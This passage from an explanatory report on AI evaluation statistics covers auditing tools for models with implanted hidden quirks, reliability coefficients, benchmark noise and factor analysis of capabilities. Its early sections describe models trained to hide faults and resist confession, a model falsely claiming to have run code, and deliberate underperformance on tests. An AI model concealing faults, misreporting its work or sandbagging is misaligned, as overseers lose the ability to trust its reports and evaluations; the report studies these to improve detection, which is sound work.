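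With this tool, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% for the most realistic training method, which builds the quirk into the model's original training data. A further 96 models learned their quirk by imitating another model's output, and the rate was 16.3% for those that imitated a trained model. So changing only how the quirk is implanted can reduce a test's measured sensitivity by a factor of almost four.

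Crude training can also make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers should check whether a model organism has kept its general abilities and still writes naturally, as well as how often it shows the fault. They examined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly the tool revealed its quirk (correlation 0.76). They saw a similar pattern when they retrained 80 models from another collection more gently. So a developer can't assume that implanted faults are easier to find and lower the sensitivity estimate to compensate.

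One alternative is to test on faults that nobody planted for research. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used open models from Chinese developers, which often give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which suggests that they contain the correct information. The researchers used 90 questions, chosen from 960 written by another language model, and took the reference answers from an uncensored model. These falsehoods are more realistic than ones planted for an experiment, but they still come from deliberate training, so they may not resemble a fault that arises by accident. The researchers also scored individual replies, so their results can't give a sensitivity for whole models.

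Kane and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison by using their method on both implanted and natural faults. Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google, tends to express apparent distress in long conversations. It relearned this behaviour by changing a smaller share of its weights than two models without the tendency needed to learn it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When it was trained to do this with 5% of the trainable weights free to change, it reached 64% of the level that full fine-tuning produced. The equivalent figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

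These results are encouraging, but finding both of two natural faults only shows that sensitivity is at least 0.22. The reference standard is also weaker than for implanted faults. Other researchers had searched for prompts that would make Qwen lash out or recommend drugs and found none, but such prompts may still exist.

### How many cases are 56 models?

The 56 AuditBench models all come from Llama 3.3 70B, and each behaviour appears in four of them, so they are not 56 independent cases. If all 896 audits with ordinary chat were independent, the 35.5% success rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the agent either always or never found a given behaviour, there would in effect be only 14 cases, and the margin would be about 25 points. The actual margin is somewhere between these, because the agent found some behaviours nearly every time and others only occasionally.

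Neither margin accounts for the models sharing a base model. Szablewski and colleagues repeated their work on a second base model, and this sometimes changed which training methods produced the most detectable quirks. AuditBench's main results come from one base model, so they provide only one case for studying how a test's accuracy varies between base models.

Szablewski and colleagues trained each version of the model with the baking quirk three times, with the data in a different order each time. The three runs usually gave almost the same detection scores, and the differences between training methods were much larger. As a way to get more test cases, three runs of an implanted fault are therefore not much better than one. This evidence covers only small models and a single quirk, which was hard to detect in every version. Runs might differ more for a natural fault, because chance could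 affect whether the fault arises at all.

### Ranking tools and learning from failures

Defenders of model organisms can reply that the success rates don't need to carry over to frontier models. AuditBench is mainly meant to compare tools, and it tests every tool on the same 56 models. If implanted faults are too easy to find, they are too easy for all the tools, and the tool that does best on them may still do best on natural faults.

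This works only if the tools rank in the same order from one kind of fault to another, and within AuditBench they don't. The tool that writes texts for the model to continue raised success to 86.6% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On models trained on conversations and given the KTO training, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of trained model, since nobody knows which kind future frontier models will resemble.

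The defenders have a better argument about failures. If a tool misses a fault that other checks have confirmed, its sensitivity for that kind of fault is below 100%, and showing this requires no clean controls. If natural faults are harder to find, the tool will probably miss those more often. Given the findings of Wang and colleagues, researchers should first check that the training hasn't damaged the model, because the damage might explain the tool's failure.

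Missed faults also limit how much a developer should conclude from a clean result. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that its model has a hidden fault, and that AuditBench's average success rates can be used as sensitivities. AuditBench doesn't provide a specificity, so this example assumes 0.95. One negative audit then lowers the probability to 5.4% if the fault is like those in the easiest group of models (sensitivity 0.513), but only to 8.3% if it is like those in the hardest group (sensitivity 0.222).

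## Does a reliability coefficient say anything about one model?

The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in a group's scores that comes from real differences between its members, so it depends on the group. Suppose a benchmark's errors have a variance of 20, whichever models take it, and researchers give it to two groups of models.

| | Models of all sizes and ages | Frontier models only |
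|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 80 | 5 |
| Variance of errors | 20 | 20 |
| Reliability coefficient | 80/100 = 0.80 | 5/25 = 0.20 |
| Standard error of measurement | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |

The benchmark's measurement error is the same size in both groups. Its reliability coefficient is lower among frontier models only because their scores are closer together. A frontier model belongs to both groups, so neither 0.80 nor 0.20 is the reliability of its score.

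The coefficient shows how well a test distinguishes between the members of a group. If true scores follow a bell curve, two models picked at random from the mixed group differ by about 10 points on average, and two frontier models by about 2.5. The error in the difference between two scores is typically √(20 + 20), or 6.3 points. The benchmark will therefore rank most pairs from the mixed group correctly, but it will often rank two frontier models in the wrong order.

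A reliability coefficient can't be calculated from only one model, because the formula for a sample variance divides by the number of subjects minus one, which is zero. Treating the variance between subjects as zero doesn't help, because the coefficient would then be zero for every test, however precise. Only the error variance is still meaningful for a single model.

The coefficient can contribute to an estimate for one model if the model is exchangeable with the group, much as a doctor can apply a group's sensitivity to a new patient. Psychologists use a formula named after Truman Kelley, which pulls a score towards the group's average:

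estimated true score = group average + reliability coefficient × (observed score − group average)

Suppose a model scores 75. If the mixed group averages 60, the estimate is 60 + 0.80 × 15, or 72. If the frontier group averages 74, the estimate is 74 + 0.20 × 1, or 74.2. The developer has to choose a reference class before using the coefficient, and the estimate depends on that choice.

### Treating the model as the subject

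Classical test theory puts all errors into one term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides score variance among subjects, items, raters, occasions and their interactions. In schools the subject is usually a pupil. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a preprint by a single author, puts an AI system in the pupil's place and language models in the place of the markers. Each score is a sum:

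score = overall average + system + item + judge + (system × item) + (system × judge) + (item × judge) + (system × item × judge) + noise between repeats

The system term is how far this system is above or below the average one. The judge term is how generous a judge is to everyone, and the system × judge term is how generous it is to this system in particular. Writing V for the variance of each term, the reliability coefficient for comparing systems is:

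coefficient = V(system) / (V(system) + V(error))

V(error) = V(system × item)/items + V(system × judge)/judges + V(system × item × judge)/(items × judges) + V(noise)/(items × judges × repeats)

The item and judge terms are missing from the error because every system faces the same items and judges. A hard item lowers all the scores and leaves their order unchanged. When a developer instead compares one model with a fixed pass mark, the error must also include V(item) and V(judge), since an unluckily hard set of items could make the model fail. A developer with one model can't separate V(item) from V(system × item), but doesn't need to, because the variance among the model's item scores, apart from noise, already combines the two.

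Anand collected about 350,000 judgments. For the three public question sets, the subjects were 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). Nine judges each scored the answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand also built a fourth set from questions on which five systems had received widely different scores. The table gives the share of variance in individual judgments that came from differences between systems.

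| Questions | All systems | Ten frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | about 4% | about 4% |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| Anand's selected questions | 16.6% | 1.9% |

These shares are low partly because they describe single judgments. Overall scores are more reliable because they average over many questions. The selected questions lost most of their power to separate systems when only frontier models remained. Arena-Hard kept most of its power, although Anand used only 17 of its questions. So narrowing the group doesn't always lower the share by much, but no one can predict the drop from the wider group's share.

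On MT-Bench, 55.7% of the variance between systems came from different prompt configurations of the same model rather than from differences between models. Counting the model as the subject lowers the highest coefficient that a single judge can achieve there from 0.60 to 0.40. The coefficient has a limit because extra questions don't reduce V(system × judge), as the formula for the error shows. The limit also depends on the judges: with the 42 systems as subjects, it is 0.60 for a panel that includes an outdated judge and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 for six current judges.

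Anand recommends reporting the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two systems that the test can distinguish from error at the 95% level. Its formula, 1.96 × √(2 × V(error)), does not include V(system). On MT-Bench, with 30 questions and one judge, the minimum detectable difference is 0.63 points on the five-point scale. Anand estimates it to within about 7%, whereas the interval for V(system) exceeds 100% of the estimate. The error terms are estimated from tens of thousands of judgments, but V(system) is estimated from only 42 systems, and asking each system more questions does not increase that number.

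The minimum detectable difference is still calculated from a group of systems. V(system × judge) is an average over all of them, so the error for a model that one judge strongly favours will be larger than the formula implies.

The method of analysis can also fix the coefficient in advance. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) examines the preferences that AI models express when researchers ask about them in different ways. The study standardised the scores within each way of asking, which sets the variance between models' overall averages to zero. A coefficient for the models would therefore always be zero, so the study reports one for each model's pattern of preferences instead.

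### Sixty thousand answers from a handful of models

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, and the study includes 60,112 scored evaluations.

For the reliability analysis, Gringras left out Gemini 3 Pro, which had no valid sycophancy results, and treated the other five models as the subjects. The coefficient for their average safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Reasonable changes to the analysis changed the estimate substantially. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.00 with the data from before any exclusions, and 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model. The intervals for these three estimates also included zero.

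Tens of thousands of answers from five models provide only five cases for estimating the variance between models. Suppose Gringras knew the five true averages exactly and they were random draws from a normal distribution. The 95% interval for the variance in the wider population would still run from 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, and asking more questions would not narrow it.

The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the random variance. A model that did better than the others on one benchmark often did worse on another, so its average depended on which four benchmarks Gringras chose. With 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds, the projected coefficient is 0.51, although this projection relies on the same five models.

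Gringras concludes that the interval doesn't support using a single overall safety score to decide whether to release a model. The conclusion is sound, but a low coefficient alone wouldn't establish it, because five equally safe models would have a coefficient of zero even if the test measured each one perfectly. The size of the error is more informative. Gringras estimates the variance between models at 0.00069, so their true averages typically differ from the mean by 2.6 percentage points. Together with the coefficient of 0.251, this implies a typical error of about 4.5 points when comparing models. An error of that size could hide a difference that matters for safety, however much the other models vary.

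### Reliability at one level of ability

A single coefficient also hides the fact that a test measures some subjects better than others. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for conditional reliability, the reliability at a particular level of ability. It relies on an item response model, which gives the chance of success from a subject's ability and an item's difficulty. Writing θ for the ability, σ² for the variance of ability across models and P for the chance of success on an item:

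conditional reliability = 1 − 1/(I(θ) × σ²)

I(θ) = the sum of P × (1 − P) over all the items

I(θ) is the test information. An item adds most to it when the model has a 50% chance of success, and almost nothing when the model is nearly certain to succeed or fail. The table assumes 100 equally difficult items and a σ² of 1. It gives ability in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success.

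| Share of items solved | Test information | Conditional reliability | Standard error of ability | Standard error of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 9 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 3.0 points |
| 98% | 1.96 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 1.4 points |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. Near the top of the scale, a large gain in ability barely changes the score. A gain of one unit raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, but from 98% only to 99.3%. A developer whose model solves 98% of a benchmark therefore has a precise score but only a rough estimate of the model's ability. Frontier models often score this high on older benchmarks, which may still have a high overall coefficient because they separate weaker models well.

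Conditional reliability still depends on the group through σ², the variance in ability. If σ² is 0.25, as it might be among models of similar ability, the value at 50% falls from 0.96 to 0.84. At 98% it is negative, because the error variance is larger than σ². The standard error of ability doesn't use σ², but it does require the difficulty of each item, which researchers usually estimate from other models' answers.

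### A true score for one subject

In 1888 Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the average judgment of competent critics as an essay's true mark, and each critic's departure from it as error. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, who gave true-score theory its modern form in 1968, instead defined a person's true score as the expected value of that person's score over repeated testing. Brennan (2021) calls the resulting equation, observed score = true score + error, deceptively simple.

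Lord and Novick's definition of a true score doesn't require a group, and neither does the corresponding error variance, which is the variance of one subject's scores around that subject's own average. But the definition does require repetitions that don't affect one another. Lord and Novick borrowed an example from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which an interviewer asks a Mr Brown the same question many times and washes his brain after each answer. Real people remember the question, get tired or learn from it, so nobody can carry out the repetitions whose average would be a person's true score.

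A developer can nearly run this experiment on an AI model, because the weights don't change between tests and each new conversation can start without any record of the last. The definition therefore fits a model better than it fits the people for whom Lord and Novick wrote it.

The developer still has to check that each repetition is a new run of the model. When Anand first asked the judges to score the same answers again, 99.8% of the repeats were identical to the last character, because the service that passed on the requests had been storing earlier replies and returning copies. Without checking the identifiers attached to the replies, Anand would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent. A company may also change a model without changing its name, in which case later runs test a different subject.

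As in a precision study of a medical device, the repetitions show only the effects of whatever changes between them. To make claims about a wider range of questions or wordings, the developer has to vary those too.

### Questions, wordings and repeated answers

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error of its score is:

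standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) = 0.018

The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or 3.5 points, on each side. The calculation uses no data from other models.

The 3.5 points include two kinds of luck, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from which questions are in the benchmark, and prediction noise comes from randomness in the model's answers. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question has no prediction noise but still has data noise. If it answers half of a large pool correctly, its score on 100 questions drawn at random from that pool will have a standard deviation of 5 questions.

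Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of noise separately for each of 16 models. Each model attempted 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times under each of two prompts. For N questions with R answers to each, the variance of one model's score is:

variance of score = (V(questions) + V(answers)/R) / N

V(questions) is how much the model's chance of success varies from one question to another. V(answers) is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. For the median model, V(answers) was 0.34 times V(questions). Applying that ratio to the model that scores 80% gives these 95% intervals, in percentage points:

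| Test | Interval for the whole pool of questions | Interval for the questions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, one answer each | ±3.5 | ±1.8 |
| 500 questions, five answers each | ±3.1 | ±0.8 |
| 500 questions, unlimited answers | ±3.0 | 0 |
| 2,500 questions, one answer each | ±1.6 | ±0.8 |

Asking each question five times narrows the interval for the whole pool only from 3.5 to 3.1 points, while collecting the same number of answers from new questions would more than halve it. Unlimited repetition would narrow it by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model whose answers varied most. Repetition has little effect because, on average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of problems.

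The right-hand column applies if the benchmark contains exactly the tasks that matter, rather than a sample of them. A developer who treats 2,500 answers to 500 questions as 2,500 independent results will get a margin of ±1.6 points. That margin should be twice as wide for the whole pool of questions, and half as wide for the 500 questions alone. Zhou and colleagues found errors of almost exactly these sizes in their own data.

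These ratios apply to programming problems at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At a higher temperature, repetition would probably help more. The benefit also varied between models, so a developer should measure the split on its own model instead of using the median. According to Zhou and colleagues, two or three runs are enough.

The same kind of noise can look small on a small benchmark. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores on 30 competition mathematics problems, averaged over 32 answers to each. Repeating the evaluation with three random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. That spread reflects only variation in the model's answers, not the choice of problems, which could contribute a standard error of up to 9 points for a model scoring 45%.

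Question wording is another source of error that may not average out over a long benchmark. Jo and Wilson (2025) point out in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that a benchmark's writers tend to phrase its questions in similar ways, so a model that handles that style poorly will do worse throughout. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks and compared each model's score on the original wording with its average score over many rewordings. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by up to 15 points in either direction.

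On a task about rhyming words, the original wording made one Llama model look worse than its average across wordings and one Qwen model look better. A developer therefore can't use other models' results to correct its own model's score for wording, and has to test its model on reworded questions.

For example, a model's average score might vary between prompt templates with a standard deviation of 3 points. If all 500 questions use one template chosen at random, the total standard error is √(1.8² + 3²), or 3.5 points, and the 95% interval widens from ±3.5 to about ±6.9. Dividing the questions at random among ten templates narrows it to about ±4.0 without requiring more answers.

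Averaging reduces error only from things that the developer has varied. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out the calculation with the model held fixed. Error from questions, rewordings and repeats shrinks as their number grows, but error from choices that stay the same throughout, such as the temperature or the scoring method, does not. The paper recommends reporting how the score changes when those choices change. It also requires rewordings to keep the task, answer format and scoring the same.

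Gringras shows why answer formats need to be treated separately. On the sycophancy benchmark, removing the multiple-choice options from otherwise identical questions raised the safety rate, the share of answers counted as safe, by 19.6 points. Some of that difference may come from the scoring method, which changed with the format. An average across the two formats would not represent the safety rate in either one.

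### Trials on a single patient

Doctors can also learn from one subject's data. In a single-patient trial, often called an n-of-1 trial, a patient takes a drug in some periods and a placebo in others, in random order and without knowing which is which. The doctor then compares the periods, and these many periods from one patient make up the sample. The method suits long-lasting, stable conditions and drugs whose effects start and wear off quickly.

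A developer can run the same kind of trial more easily on a model. If each conversation starts afresh, the effects of one condition can't carry over into the next, and the model can answer the same question under both. Suppose a developer asks 500 questions with and without a new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The model answers 340 correctly both times, 60 only with the new prompt and 35 only without it. It scores 80% with the new prompt and 75% without it, and the 95% interval for the difference is 5 ± 3.8 points. If the same scores had come from two separate sets of 500 questions, the interval would have been about 5 ± 5.2 points, which includes zero.

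Such a trial can find effects that a group average hides. One of the scaffolds Gringras tested, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to the model in separate calls and combines the replies. It lowered the safety rate by 7.3 points on average. But on the sycophancy questions, it lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised it for Llama 4 by 18.8 points. The average would have misled both developers, but each could have found the right direction of the effect by running a trial on its own model.

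Single-patient trials measure the difference a treatment makes, not whether the patient has the disease. If a patient always overstates her pain by two points, the error cancels when the doctor compares two periods but remains in every individual reading. A developer who wants to know how safe or capable a model is, and not just whether a change improved it, still has to deal with such errors.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

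Gringras found an error of this kind in a program for scoring answers. When the program couldn't find an answer in the expected place, it looked for a capital letter standing alone. If a model began with "I can determine that", the program recorded its answer as option I. One agent framework (ready-made software for building scaffolds) encouraged long replies and another encouraged single letters, so the error widened the gap between them to 48 percentage points on a test of factual recall. Correcting the program reduced the gap to 15 points. Running the test again would have produced the same false gap with a narrower interval. Gringras found the error by reading the models' replies.

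A researcher can detect some constant errors by changing the condition that keeps them constant. When Anand asked judges to choose the better of two answers, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often if its answer came first. Reversing the order revealed this effect, which repeating the comparison in the same order could not have done. The method finds only errors that the researcher thinks to test for.

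A test can also fail to bring out what a model can do, which researchers call a failure of elicitation. The prompt may be unclear, the model may lack a tool it needs, or it may be underperforming deliberately. Suppose a model completes 2% of 500 dangerous tasks. The 95% interval is about ±1.2 points, which rules out a success rate of 10% only for this prompt, these tools and this number of attempts. The same model might complete 30% with a better scaffold, even though its true score under the original conditions would still be 2%.

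Testing under several sets of conditions is better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. If a model completes 30% of the tasks with any one scaffold, it can complete about that many, however badly it does with the others. Low scores with every scaffold are weaker evidence that it can't do the tasks, because it might have done better with a scaffold that nobody tried.

Repeated tests of one model also can't show what would have happened if the developer had trained it again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* lists the random seed and the number of training steps among the sources of variation in a score, but both are fixed once training ends. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports a standard deviation of only 0.3 points between three separate runs of its training method. With so few runs, however, the 95% interval for that standard deviation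 extends to about 1.9 points, assuming a bell curve. The runs also further trained an existing model, so they provide little evidence about training a frontier model from the beginning. A developer needs to know how another run might turn out to predict the next model's behaviour, but not to decide whether to release a particular set of weights.

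## What do factor analyses across many models show?

Some researchers compare the scores of many models to find out which abilities tend to occur together. Repeated tests of one model can show how precise its scores are, but they cannot show this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on more than a dozen benchmarks and calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed. The median correlation was 0.73, and it was nearly as high for pairs on different subjects as for pairs on the same subject.

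In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people's test scores. People who did well on one mental test usually did well on the others, and Spearman proposed that a single unobserved quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explained this pattern. Psychologists study such ideas with factor analysis, which explains correlations among many scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. Several groups have now applied it to AI models instead of people.

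### How factor analysis works

The researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. With one factor, each rescaled score is a sum:

score = loading × factor score + remainder

The factor score varies only between models, and the loading varies only between benchmarks. The remainder is whatever else affected this model's score on this benchmark, including measurement error.

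The researchers observe only the scores, so they search for loadings that reproduce the correlations. If the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to one another, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. The square of a loading is the share of that benchmark's variance that the factor explains. For example:

| | Mathematics | Programming | Science | History |
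|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Predicted correlation with mathematics | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Share of variance explained | 81% | 64% | 49% | 36% |

This factor explains an average of 57.5% of the variance in the four benchmarks. It predicts a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, between science and history. If the real correlation were 0.80, one factor would not be enough, and researchers might add another for factual knowledge. They often choose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only those that explain more variance than factors found in tables of random numbers.

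Fit indices measure how well the finished model reproduces the data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the usual thresholds:

| Index | What it measures | Acceptable | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Improvement over a model in which all the benchmarks are unrelated | at least 0.90 | at least 0.95 |
| RMSEA | Misfit, adjusted for the model's complexity | at most 0.10 | at most 0.06 |
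| SRMR | Typical gap between real and predicted correlations | at most 0.10 | at most 0.06 |

In an exploratory analysis, every benchmark may load on every factor, and the researchers interpret the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, they set some loadings to zero in advance, so the data can contradict their theory. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out two extreme theories that researchers can test this way. In one, each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the rest. In the other, a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common.

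An exploratory analysis with several factors has no unique solution. For example, some models might be better with words and others with numbers, even though models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. One solution has a verbal factor and a numerical factor that correlate with each other. Another has a general factor and a factor for leaning towards words over numbers. Both reproduce the same correlations between test scores, and researchers choose between them in a step called rotation. The number of factors and the share of variance each explains partly reflect the researchers' choices.

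### From three factors to one

In the early study *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. Their exploratory analysis produced three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance.

The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues expected this from such a small sample, since the analysis had to estimate more than 100 quantities from 29 models. They repeated it with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and again found three factors, but this second analysis used the same 29 models.

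Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, many of them near-copies of one another. They used a clustering method to remove redundant models, dropped some that were no longer on the site, and then removed models of the same size with similar names. This left 591 models with scores on 12 tests, nine of them from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

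Ilić and Gignac's confirmatory model, based on a theory of human intelligence, had four kinds of ability beneath a general factor. It failed because the solution contained negative variances, which are impossible. Simpler models with one or two factors also fitted badly. They then built a model with a general factor for all 12 tests, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. It had a CFI of 0.984 and an SRMR of 0.025, but its RMSEA of 0.089 was slightly above their limit of 0.08. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

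Ilić and Gignac chose this structure after others had failed on the same data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than if they had specified it in advance. They found similar results in samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, but these samples overlap with the 591 and so aren't an independent check.

A single factor also dominates newer data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76.

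A general factor covers only what the benchmarks measure. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, however, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the puzzles may be more closely related to general ability than this correlation suggests.

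Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a smaller general dimension in a more varied set of benchmarks, including image tests and computer tasks. It uses principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of the scores with the most variance and has no separate term for error. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant, and models that scored high on it did well on long computer tasks but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

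The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so models that were good at one ability tended to be good at the others. A general factor could account for those correlations, so finding three factors doesn't rule one out. The study's data are too limited to show whether three abilities describe the models better than one general ability with some specialisation.

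### Size and release date

Models differ in ways that people don't. The largest has hundreds of times as many parameters, or weights, as the smallest, and newer models usually do better on everything. Either difference could make unrelated skills correlate across models. A variable that produces a correlation between two others this way is called a confounder.

Suppose that two benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.7 with model size. Size alone would give them a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, with each other. If their actual correlation is 0.75, the correlation among models of the same size is:

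(0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.51

In this example, size accounts for some of the agreement between the benchmarks but leaves much of it unexplained. The real data look similar. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, so a straight-line relationship with size accounts for 29% of the factor's variance.

Release date has a similar effect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the largest component explained 90% of the variance. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's upward trend over time, the component still explained 77%. The fact that models generally improved over time had therefore inflated the component, but was not its only source.

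Krakauer also compared models released in different periods, using four benchmarks. The largest component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024. He suggests that abilities are separating as developers build models that specialise in reasoning, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. If four models had random scores on four unrelated benchmarks, the largest component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% is little evidence of how closely the abilities are related.

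The share of variance that a factor explains, like a reliability coefficient, falls if the models in the group are more alike. So even with enough models, a falling share wouldn't necessarily mean that abilities had separated. If a factor explains 75% of the variance across all models, but its variance among frontier models is only a tenth as large and the other sources of variance stay the same size, it explains 7.5/(7.5 + 25), or 23%, of the variance among frontier models.

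### Separating size from capability

Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the usual statistical sense, and argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. His structured capabilities model adds size to factor analysis. Each capability depends partly on the logarithm of the parameter count, and the capabilities determine the scores, with some error.

He compared this model with plain factor analysis on 4,395 AI models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language problems. Both versions had five factors, and he ran each on raw and transformed scores. The transformation adjusts for guessing and converts the scores to log-odds, which don't level off near the top as percentages do.

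Plain factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the five factors explained together. An S-shaped relationship with model size accounted for 47% of the variation in models' scores on this factor. The table compares the two versions on the transformed scores. AIC and BIC fall when a statistical model makes the data more probable and rise with each extra quantity it estimates, so lower values are better.

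| | Plain factor analysis | Structured capabilities model |
|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 |
| Largest three factors' shares of the explained variance | 41%, 37%, 14% | 41%, 36%, 14% |

After Kearns transformed the scores, the dominant factor split into three whether or not the model included size, so the split came from the transformation. The last row of the table therefore doesn't support his conclusion that including size shows the dominant factor to be an illusion.

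The fit indices are also inconclusive. CFI, RMSEA and SRMR are slightly better without size, while AIC and BIC are better with it. The better AIC and BIC show that size helps predict a model's scores, but this would be true whether or not larger models had more general ability. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task separately, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained.

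Some of what remained could still come from differences in scale, because models with the same number of parameters can be trained with very different amounts of data and computing power. Other evidence suggests that the kind of training matters more than size. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight factors and reports that adding parameters made little difference to seven of them. High scores depended mainly on how well a model's design and training data matched the skill being measured.

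Larger models might do better on everything because size gives them some general ability, or because it helps them learn each skill separately. Adding size to a factor analysis doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so even a perfect correlation between the general factor and size wouldn't show that general ability is an illusion.

### What a factor says about one model

Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the contingent world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the weakness of Claude models in advanced mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated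 on programming and its gains there apparently hadn't carried over to mathematics.

Psychologists face the same problem with people. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in 2003 that a factor explaining differences between people need not correspond to anything within each person. Molenaar argued in 2004 that patterns of difference between people match patterns of change within one person only if everyone follows the same statistical pattern and that pattern stays the same over time.

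An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Four models learn programming and history separately, and both skills grow with size:

| Model | Parameters | Programming score | History score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion | 20 | 30 |
| B | 10 billion | 40 | 45 |
| C | 100 billion | 60 | 60 |
| D | 1,000 billion | 80 | 75 |
| C after extra training in programming | 100 billion | 75 | 60 |

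Across models A to D, programming and history scores correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the variance. A model that scores 20 points higher in programming also scores 15 points higher in history. The developer of model C then trains it further on programming, which raises its programming score by 15 points. If the factor described an ability inside the model, its history score should rise by about 11 points, to 71. It stays at 60 because the developer has improved one skill without making the model larger.

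A finished model has no general factor of its own, in the sense of abilities that rise and fall together. A person's good or bad day can affect many skills at once, but a model's weights don't change between tests. If the developer runs model C 100 times on both benchmarks, the scores will vary a little because its answers are partly random. A lucky run in programming doesn't make a lucky run in history more likely, so the correlation across the 100 runs will be close to zero, even though the same two benchmarks correlate perfectly across the four models.

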